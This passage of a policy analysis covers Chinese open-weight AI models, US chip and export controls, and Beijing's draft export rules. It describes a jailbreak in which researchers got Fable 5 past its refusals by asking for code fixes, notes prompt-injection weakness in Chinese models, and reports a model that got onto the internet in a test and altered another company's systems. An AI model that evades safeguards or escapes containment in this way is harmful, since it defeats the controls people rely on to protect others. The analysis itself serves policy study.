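Chinese developers also save money by catching up rather than looking for the next big advance, because somebody has already shown what works. Lambert thinks this accounts for much of their efficiency. They would keep this advantage even if American companies blocked every attempt at distillation, since they only need to see what a new model can do.

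### Chip controls and limits on American open release

Controls on chips and controls on model weights are separate measures, and the November rule changed them in opposite directions. It made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips, but it also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and nobody had ever enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that the withdrawal removed the export classification for AI model weights, which ended a planned control on them. A person can consistently support the chip restriction and oppose limits on American open release.

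Evidence for controlling chips is often poor evidence for restricting American open-weight models. If losing access to chips would delay Kimi K4 by six months, that is a reason to control chips, but it doesn't show that stopping an American company from publishing another model like Inkling would delay K4 at all. For models below the open frontier, the futility argument holds however the dispute over chips and distillation is resolved, because the Chinese models that make such a ban pointless are already on people's servers.

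Above the frontier, the two measures support each other. A model's weights result from all the computing used to train it. If an American laboratory published the weights of a model well ahead of K3, a Chinese developer that couldn't rent enough chips to train a similar one could download it and train it further for much less money. The developer could also distil the model on private servers, where no American company would see the requests or could block the account. A single release of this kind would undo much of the benefit of years of chip restrictions meant to keep Chinese developers behind, and the more effective the restrictions had been, the greater the loss would be.

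## Why Chinese developers publish weights and what could stop them

The chip shortage that slows Chinese developers also gives them a reason to publish weights. A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to serve all its customers, and many of those same chips to train its next model. If it publishes the weights, people abroad can run the model on their own hardware or rent it from an American host. Chip controls therefore delay Chinese models but make developers more willing to release them openly. The futility argument holds only if the releases continue, which depends on what else developers gain from them and on whether Beijing keeps allowing them.

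### What the developers gain

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, gives several motives for publishing weights besides the shortage of chips. Other startups learned from the attention DeepSeek got in January 2025 that an open release could attract investors and recruits. Alibaba, a very large cloud company, has a further motive because people who build products on Qwen may go on to buy its cloud services. Cheap open models also undercut American companies that charge high prices, which may please officials who resent the chip controls.

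Publishing weights also lets developers benefit from other people's unpaid work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared 189 official Chinese and American releases with 1,792 versions that other people adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, though the advantage shrank as the models got larger. Developers can study these adaptations and use the same methods in their next models.

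The Chinese government was encouraging open-source technology long before DeepSeek existed. Its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy promoted open and collaborative innovation, the five-year plan that began in 2021 made open source part of national digital policy, and the 2025 "AI Plus" policy called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Jin and colleagues find that officials have three aims in such documents: to get more people building on shared technology, to gain a say in technical standards, and to depend less on foreign suppliers.

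Open release has also given China some influence abroad. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies refer to Chinese open models in their papers, but American patents almost never mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies leave the names out of patents from legal caution and use the models more than they admit. Publication delay may also explain some of the absence, since patent applications usually stay secret for eighteen months.

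Not all of these motives will last. A startup needs attention most when nobody has heard of it, and a company with plenty of chips can serve its own customers. If Moonshot became rich and had enough computing power, it would have less reason to let other companies sell its best model.

### Whether American restrictions caused the openness

Jin and colleagues also tested whether American pressure had pushed China towards open AI. They counted forks (copies that programmers make of a project to use or change it) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared activity in the weeks around four American measures: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip export controls of October 2022, and the revisions to those controls in October 2023 and December 2024.

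After these events, the average project related to language models gained 0.143 more forks a week from users the study classed as Chinese than in the week before, compared with 0.012 more from users it classed as American. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks, and it was largest around the measures that restricted access to chips. Jin and colleagues made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models, which should remove the effect of anything that influenced all programming in China at the time.

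The paper's method for sorting users by country is crude. It counts every fork made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Some of the supposedly Chinese response must have come from elsewhere.

The timing of the events is also a problem. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four measures, and a popular Chinese model would attract Chinese programmers regardless of US policy. The week before the October 2022 controls overlapped with China's National Day holiday, so part of the rise afterward may come from people returning to work. The comparison with other projects would correct for the holiday if it affected both kinds of project equally, but it can't correct for the release of V3.

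Even a perfect count of forks would be weak evidence of why companies publish weights. A fork shows that a programmer chose to use an open project, and that project may well be American, since Chinese developers also widely adopted American open models. The evidence that Chinese researchers published more on doing AI with less computing power after the 2022 controls has a similar weakness. The study subtracts the number of American papers on the topic from the number of Chinese ones, and that gap would grow even if Chinese researchers had simply published more on every topic.

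Jin and colleagues call their results an association. They note that both governments were promoting open-source AI before the controls escalated, so the controls can't have started the policy. The controls quite plausibly strengthened it, since a company that might lose access to foreign technology has good reason to prefer models it can keep. But the study doesn't show how many releases would have happened without the controls, and it gives no reason to expect that Chinese companies would stop publishing if the United States lifted them.

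### Developers that held models back

Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own servers. Webster thinks it probably did so for commercial reasons, because Alibaba has more machines than the startups and wants customers for its other services. But in August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under terms that, like Kimi K3's, seek a share of the revenue from outside hosts. These terms could keep developers publishing weights for longer, since they earn something from copies they don't run themselves. If the hosts won't pay, developers have more reason to keep their next models closed.

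Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks for a different reason. The company had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. It also admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai still published them, arguing that defenders need open models as much as attackers do, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

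Moonshot made a more lasting concession with Kimi K3.1 Pro, since it says it removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Neither company kept its model closed permanently for safety reasons. So far, Chinese developers concerned about misuse have briefly delayed a release or made the model less dangerous. One flagship model did stay closed, apparently for business reasons.

### Deliberations in Beijing

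The government could impose a much longer delay. In May 2026, Chinese legal experts met to discuss how to regulate open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the experts proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them within China.

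Officials were discussing limits similar to those in the jurists' proposal, which is not itself policy. The same report, published on 8 July, describes meetings over the previous month between the Commerce Ministry and companies that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the meetings said the talks covered limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence, and restricting who may invest in AI startups. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

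Officials seem to have had two concerns, which point to different policies. Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which could exploit flaws in Chinese software and might be used by Washington against China. That is a reason to strengthen Chinese defences and perhaps build a Chinese equivalent, but it doesn't by itself explain cutting off foreigners' access to Chinese models. The other concern was keeping valuable technology in China. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its two-billion-dollar purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China, and in June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals. A government that mainly wants to prevent misuse can restrict only the weights and let foreigners rent a monitored model, but it would have to restrict both if its main aim were to deny rivals an advantage.

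### What Xi said in July

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as proof that Beijing had decided in favour of open weights whatever the risks. Jin and colleagues quote it as a sign of how explicit state support had become.

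Webster reads the line in the context of the whole speech. Xi offered four views on the international development of AI. The first was about openness and innovation, but in the second he called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. He closed by calling for better measures against "loss of control". Chinese officials use "control" broadly, so the phrase covers more than an AI system escaping its operators, but Webster thinks it surely includes that.

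Chinese policy has long paired openness with security. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and one of China's main regulations on generative AI requires the state to give the two equal weight. The phrase "open source and openness" also predates today's models. It comes from a 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters meant open-source development and technology sharing in general.

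Xi therefore committed Beijing to less than the quotation suggests. He endorsed open source but reserved the right to limit it, without saying where the limit would be. The Wire China similarly concluded that openness had suited both Beijing and the industry so far, but limits might now be necessary.

### Which risks might change the policy

Webster reasons that Chinese officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because Beijing could have stopped their release and didn't. Officials would probably step in only if a model posed a danger that other precautions couldn't reduce enough and that outweighed what China gains in business and reputation.

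Webster doubts the common prediction among foreign commentators that the Communist Party will turn against open models once dissidents can use them. People in China have to identify themselves to get online and to use the main platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to reach a large audience, with or without AI. Developers also train some political restraint into the weights. A dissident might remove it by fine-tuning, but running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the dissident would still face surveillance.

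Hacking is a more likely reason for a change of policy. A criminal could use a Chinese model to attack Chinese companies, or an attack with one elsewhere could damage China's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. But China was already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage before these models existed, and a better model helps only attackers who also have the skill and computing power to use it. Webster isn't sure that many attackers want to harm China and lack only a stronger open model.

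Webster published this analysis on 17 August, while Z.ai was still holding back GLM-5.3, and asked what would happen if a Chinese release became as capable as Mythos. Within weeks, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, and the Chinese government did not visibly object. Hacking skill at the level that alarmed Washington in April was evidently not enough by itself to make Beijing block a release.

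Biological and chemical weapons might worry officials more. Webster suggests that the leadership could take notice if someone showed, ideally only in a laboratory, that a model can help make a new pathogen. Even then, instead of banning open release, the government could require developers to leave dangerous information out of the training data or train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals are a poor safeguard once people can fine-tune the weights, but Chinese officials might still decide that these measures are enough.

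### Why a follower can wait

Several Chinese experts gave Webster another reason for Beijing's patience. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, American companies will probably encounter any new danger first. Chinese officials could then block the next open release in time, or allow it with whatever precautions worked in the United States.

This is a sensible way to deal with dangers that appear as soon as a company builds a capable model, such as a system that disobeys its operators in testing. It works less well for dangers that come from publication. American companies keep their strongest models closed, so their experience won't show what criminals would do with an unfiltered copy. The first real evidence of that may come from a Chinese release, which nobody can withdraw.

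The follower also needs time to recognise a problem and agree on a response. If the lag is as short as GLM-5.3's at building exploits, and investigators take three months to understand an incident, Chinese officials would have only a few weeks to decide whether to allow the next model's release. Webster mentions a prediction by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced releases. Nobody knows whether Beijing would do so before a Chinese model that could cause similar harm had been released.

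### The draft export rules of October 2026

China's commerce and science ministries have since proposed, on 16 October, adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The list bans exports of "prohibited" technologies and sets conditions, such as a licence, on exports of "restricted" ones (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025, in translation).

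The draft is much milder on open-weight models than the talks in July suggested. A developer that wants to open-source a restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence and could in practice go ahead once it had filed the paperwork, according to the ministry's answers to reporters in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Technology that is already public through open release or academic papers would be exempt, as would access to a restricted model through an app, website or API. Installing a restricted model for a customer abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could also get an automatic licence.

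These exemptions suggest that Beijing isn't mainly trying to deny foreigners the use of Chinese AI. They don't fit a strict policy against misuse either, since developers can still release the weights to everyone. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) offers a more modest explanation: the rules could let companies keep expanding abroad while helping the government see what leaves the country.

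*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV has given the draft export controls' criteria for large models. A model meets them if it used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, has more than two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what the state classes as core data, and restrict those trained on "important data" regardless of size.

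The size criterion is a poor guide to hacking skill. Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) and Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion) exceed the size threshold, but GLM-5.3, the best of the three at hacking, is built on a base model with only 744 billion. A successor to GLM-5.3 might still qualify through its ranking, depending on which ranking officials use.

Two other entries in the draft could matter more. The ministries want to restrict AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities and to prohibit AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. If these entries cover only specialised tools, they won't affect general models. But GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, and officials could decide that a general model with this ability falls under the prohibition. The automatic licence would then not help, because prohibited exports can't be licensed. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber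 Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports both the proposal and that GLM-5.3 was already available for download. The exemption for public technology appears to cover GLM-5.3 itself, so a strict reading would affect only later models.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October and must continue until the final list takes effect. The ministry asks them to name the recipient and the destination country, which is hard to apply to a file that anyone may download. The requirement hasn't stopped open releases. The CCTV-linked account wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered and obtained the right to open-source their technology and license it abroad. Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights about two weeks later.

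Beijing has therefore decided, for now, to let the releases continue while it builds the means to stop them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, describes the proposal similarly. Once developers have to file before each major release, the government can make an automatic licence discretionary by changing a rule. The ministry says it will keep adjusting the list as technology develops.

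### What a Chinese halt would change

If Beijing stopped all new open releases, everyone who has already downloaded GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would still have it. Hosts outside China could go on selling access, and the attacker who broke into South Korean banks with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash could do so again. People would also keep fine-tuning the models and building better tools around them, although the results from Jin and colleagues suggest that outsiders add less to large models than to small ones.

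If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the halt would affect future models. Closed models would keep improving, while the best downloadable ones would improve much more slowly until a developer elsewhere caught up with the Chinese developers and published its weights. American and European companies also release weights, but in July the strongest American open models were a class below Kimi K3. A model that an American company withholds today might go unmatched by any open model for a year or two instead of five or six months.

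Without Chinese releases, sophisticated attackers could still get models in other ways, such as theft. In the example of Commey's method, the gang waits four months on average because it can either steal a model or use a Chinese release. It would wait a year if it could only steal one. Amateurs who can't steal a model would have to wait until somebody published one.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the Chinese state would lose no capability, because the companies would still have their models and could supply them to the government. Legitimate users abroad would lose most. Scientists and startups that build on Chinese weights could keep the versions they have, but these would gradually fall behind. A company in Hugging Face's position, investigating an attack while closed models refuse its requests for help, would be relying on a model that became more outdated each year.

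A partial halt seems more likely than a complete one, given the exemptions in the draft and the benefits China gets from openness. A halt that covered only the largest models could miss the successors to GLM-5.3, and much of the hacking risk would remain. A halt based on how well models hack in tests would do more to slow attackers and would leave most ordinary users with the models they want.

An American official deciding whether to keep a model off the internet can't know which of these policies Beijing will choose. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that a Chinese equivalent is available for download after five months, and a one-in-four chance that Beijing holds it back for another year. The expected delay is then eight months instead of five, which makes the restriction more valuable than the measured lag suggests. But defenders who planned on eight months would have a three-in-four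 chance of getting only five.

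## What American and allied measures can reach

The United States and its allies can act only on the people and organizations their own laws reach. These include their developers, their agencies and any company that hosts models or sells products on their territory, but not a criminal abroad who has a copy of GLM-5.3. Officials may want to keep a dangerous capability from attackers, stop companies at home from depending on Chinese suppliers, or keep models with hidden flaws out of important systems. A measure can do a lot to reduce dependence without hindering attackers at all.

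### The diffusion rule

The first American export control on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would divert a model when a better one was freely available.

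The Bureau had in effect tied its control to the most capable open-weight models, so each stronger Chinese release would have freed more American models from it. That makes sense if the aim is to keep capabilities from attackers. But the rule did not cover open publication, where a limit could do the most good. An American company would have needed a licence to send a very capable model's weights privately to customers in many countries, but it could have published the same weights for everyone without one.

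In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). A year later the Bureau had not published a replacement (Malay Mail, 2026), and the rule was not formally withdrawn until the chip rule of November 2026.

### The order of June 2026

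On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both to every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers, including Americans.

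The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and described its method in comments quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, using open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When the model refused, they asked it to fix the code instead, then manually turned its answers into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several steps. Moussouris argued that these were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not block them without making the model worse at repairing software.

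Forty-two security executives and researchers asked the Commerce Department to lift the order. They argued that other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had comparable abilities, and that the order took the best tools from defenders without slowing attackers. Anthropic later tested the first claim on the flaws in the Amazon report, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

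Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but anyone with Kimi K2.7 and the same code can check at least part of its account. The futility argument was right about the behaviour that prompted the order, but the security experts went too far in treating the whole class of models as replaceable. Mythos 5 was far better than GLM-5.2, released that week, at turning known flaws into working attacks. The government may have feared that a broader jailbreak would unlock the same ability in Fable 5, which would have been serious. Nobody had found such a jailbreak, but Anthropic wrote that somebody probably would eventually.

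On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the order's controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models, and the Amazon technique would have scored very low on it.

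Foreigners could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what had changed to address the government's concern about foreign users. The restrictions had a more lasting effect on American companies. In the last week of June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

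The order's legal basis is also shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. It had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but according to Just Security none had been so broad. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. Handing over the weights probably would count as a release, but the regulations exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. The government therefore has a fairly good case for restricting weights that a company has kept private, a doubtful one for restricting access to a closed model, and hardly any for restricting weights on a public website.

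### Z.ai and the Entity List

Z.ai is the best test of what Washington can do about a Chinese developer. It had been on the Entity List for seventeen months when it released GLM-5.2. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an interagency committee that adds companies by majority vote had listed it in January 2025 under its old name, Zhipu.

The list controls exports to a company and does not forbid Americans to download what the company publishes. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites a source who said that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence, but Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise. Hugging Face, which is based in New York, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered, and Commerce Department testers ran the model too. Two large American coding platforms, Cursor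 and Windsurf, have also integrated Z.ai's models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. A listing may still worry a cautious bank's lawyers, but that is a weaker effect than a ban.

The listing didn't prevent Z.ai from training the model either. Tom's Hardware reports that the company purportedly used only Huawei's Ascend chips. If so, Z.ai managed without American chips, the main thing the listing could deny it. The model might have been better, or ready sooner, with American chips, so the listing may have caused some delay. But it didn't keep the finished model from anyone. In the week when foreigners lost access to Fable 5, many of them could download GLM-5.2 from a company on the American trade blacklist, and within days Z.ai's market value passed HK$1 trillion (about US$128 billion).

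Officials have been slower to list the other developers. In 2025 a committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies, but the administration held back for fear of raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July 2026 an official said talks about adding Moonshot were preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Moonshot may have more to lose than Z.ai did, since it has been looking for Nvidia's newest chips. A listing might delay Kimi K4, but K3 would remain available.

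### What officials considered after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 revived several ideas that the administration had dropped the year before. In 2025, according to Axios, officials had considered using the Entity List, an intelligence advisory against Chinese models, an order making American hosts liable for security breaches, and rules to keep Chinese models out of domestic supply chains. Colleagues who disliked regulation blocked all of them, but some of those colleagues had left by July 2026. Just Security reports that officials also floated a national emergency declaration, which would let the president restrict dealings with Chinese developers, and a ban on their models in government systems.

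| Measure | Whom it would bind | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies that supply the developer | Delay its next model |
| Emergency powers | Americans who do business with the developer | Block payments and licence agreements |
| Liability for hosts | American cloud companies | Make hosts test a model or drop it |
| Ban in government systems | Agencies, and perhaps contractors | Keep the model away from official data |
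| Official warning | Nobody | Put off cautious customers |

None of these measures binds an attacker who has already downloaded the weights. Stricter measures also face legal obstacles. The emergency powers statute bars the president from controlling "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether AI models or their answers count. Sharma argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that a real ban on downloading may be unlawful, and that this is why every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchases. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

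American sanctions would have the least effect on developers with the most permissive licences. If an order forbade Americans to sign agreements with Moonshot, big American hosts could not lawfully offer K3, but they could still offer GLM-5.2, whose licence requires no agreement.

Pressure on hosts is more promising than the other measures. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on open weights can be enforced. People have to get the file from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers at a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. MacCarthy compares the common objection that a ban is unenforceable to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and notes that many countries have banned guns and become safer.

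The comparison works better for amateurs than for gangs. Kimi K3 is much easier to copy than a gun, and one surviving copy can supply any number of people. But K3 needs two servers of expensive chips, and some amateurs would give up if they couldn't rent them from a reputable American company and had to find a less reputable one elsewhere. Discouraging them has some value, because in Commey's model the harm done by such opportunists matters more than almost anything else. The drawback is that an American host can watch for attacks and give its records to the police, while an offshore host may do neither. MacCarthy acknowledges that companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and would solve it by cooperating with China.

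### The industry letters and Anthropic's reply

Technology companies answered the talk of bans with two letters. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Without mentioning China, they argued that open weights give startups and universities models they could never train, keep prices down, and let customers avoid depending on a single provider. They conceded that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

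The other letter came closer to the real dispute. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies asked the administration for continued access to "open models already available worldwide", with proportionate safeguards, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. The request is sound for models that are already on the internet. But neither that request nor the claim in Nvidia's letter that broad access helps defenders settles what should happen to an American model that would be more capable than any existing open model. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and cloud companies rent out those chips.

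David Sacks, who advises the White House from outside, in turn accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. One of Axios' sources said these laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for a ban every three to five months.

Anthropic did not sign, and in a July 2026 statement Amodei denied that the company had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning their use by American businesses would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. His larger fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. A model trained in secret for the Chinese army would serve that purpose best, so this danger depends little on whether Chinese companies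 publish their weights.

Amodei proposed three other measures: tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two affect the developer before a model exists, so they could delay a substitute. Just Security reads the proposal as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's open competitors, since officials could ban Chinese models on unproven accusations of distillation while approving open models from Nvidia or Mistral. Anthropic would gain if Chinese models became scarcer, but Amodei asked for measures against distillation, and a government could fine a company for harvesting another model's answers without banning the company's own model. Just Security suggests taking accusations of intellectual property theft to the International Trade Commission, which can hear the evidence and keep infringing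 products off the American market.

### The voluntary framework of August 2026

The administration settled on supporting open models while accusing Moonshot of theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described this position as a possible basis for acting against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights. The AI testing framework that the White House adopted in August took the same approach. Developers may submit closed models to the government before release for review under agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text expressly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release.

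Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. He is right, because a Chinese company has little reason to seek Washington's approval. But the framework also leaves out American open models, which Washington can reach. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, a setup mistake let version 1.1, a closed model, get onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which it could then never recall. Under the framework as MacCarthy understands it, version 1.2 would escape the review meant for closed models like version 1.1, which Meta could switch off.

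Neither the diffusion rule nor the August framework covers an American model that is more capable than any existing open-weight model and whose developer is about to publish it. In practice, the strongest American models stay closed only because their developers choose not to release the weights.

### The House report and dependence at home

In April 2026 two House committees began to investigate how American companies use Chinese models, and on 20 November their Republican chairmen published the results. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also considers whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. It concludes that American developers did not yet offer an open model with the same combination of price and performance as the Chinese models.

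IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what Airbnb and DoorDash told the lawmakers. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had spent at least 5,000 dollars each on running 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sanctions on payments would not affect them.

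Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the base model. A Cursor customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models would have had no way to do so.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese open-weight models with the equipment Huawei and ZTE sold to American telephone companies. Small rural carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned them in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a five-billion-dollar programme to remove it. The committee thinks the models could be worse, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

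DoorDash's evidence suggests a milder problem. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one model, which is part of a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Sharma argues that the comparison with Huawei doesn't hold for a model file, because a user can keep it indefinitely and its maker can't switch it off. In Sharma's view, dependence would come from needing the developer's next release and from having tools and trained engineers built up around one family of models. That is a risk for a company that expects Moonshot to keep giving away models, and it would become more serious if Beijing stopped the releases.

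Running a model on American servers does not remove the separate risk of hidden flaws. Just Security cites a CrowdStrike test in which DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request touched on topics that the Communist Party finds sensitive. The Commerce Department's testers also found Chinese models easier to mislead with instructions hidden in a web page or document. R1 is now an old model, and the CrowdStrike result doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw, but a company that installs the faulty code is exposed whether or not the flaw was deliberate.

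The chairmen's twelve recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a bar on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Companies would also have to keep an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product and where they came from. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September Congress was already advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

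These are sensible answers to dependence and hidden flaws. With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot, and a power company has good reason to know what runs its controls. But the bar could deny a power company under attack the kind of help that Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2. Congress could avoid this with an exception for investigating attacks, at least until an American open model is good enough.

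The recommendations do much less about the danger the chairmen stress in their foreword, that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 and use it to hack. A bar on federal contractors would not have stopped the attacker who broke into South Korean banks, and it would not stop the Chinese military, which in July 2026 invited bids for a cyber training facility that had to use DeepSeek. The proposals to share threat information and strengthen defences come closest to dealing with an attacker who already has the weights.

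### Market access tied to safety tests

Several writers would replace bans based on a model's country of origin with tests that every capable model must pass. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published by Just Security, proposes admitting a model to the American market only after it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and removing it if later tests reveal a flaw. China already does something similar by requiring developers to satisfy its internet regulator about political content before they offer a model to the public. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body for such testing, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would assign the testing to CAISI and a network of approved auditors.

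*Test, Standardize, Restrict* sets out how Washington could begin under existing law. The Commerce Department's standards agency can already publish voluntary guidelines, which contracts often make binding later. CAISI could test Chinese models regularly for about $60 million a year. If the results were bad enough, Commerce could use its powers over foreign technology to bar American companies from hosting particular models. It used those powers in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and in January 2025 against Chinese technology in connected cars. Hosts have done little testing themselves. Microsoft tells customers that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones.

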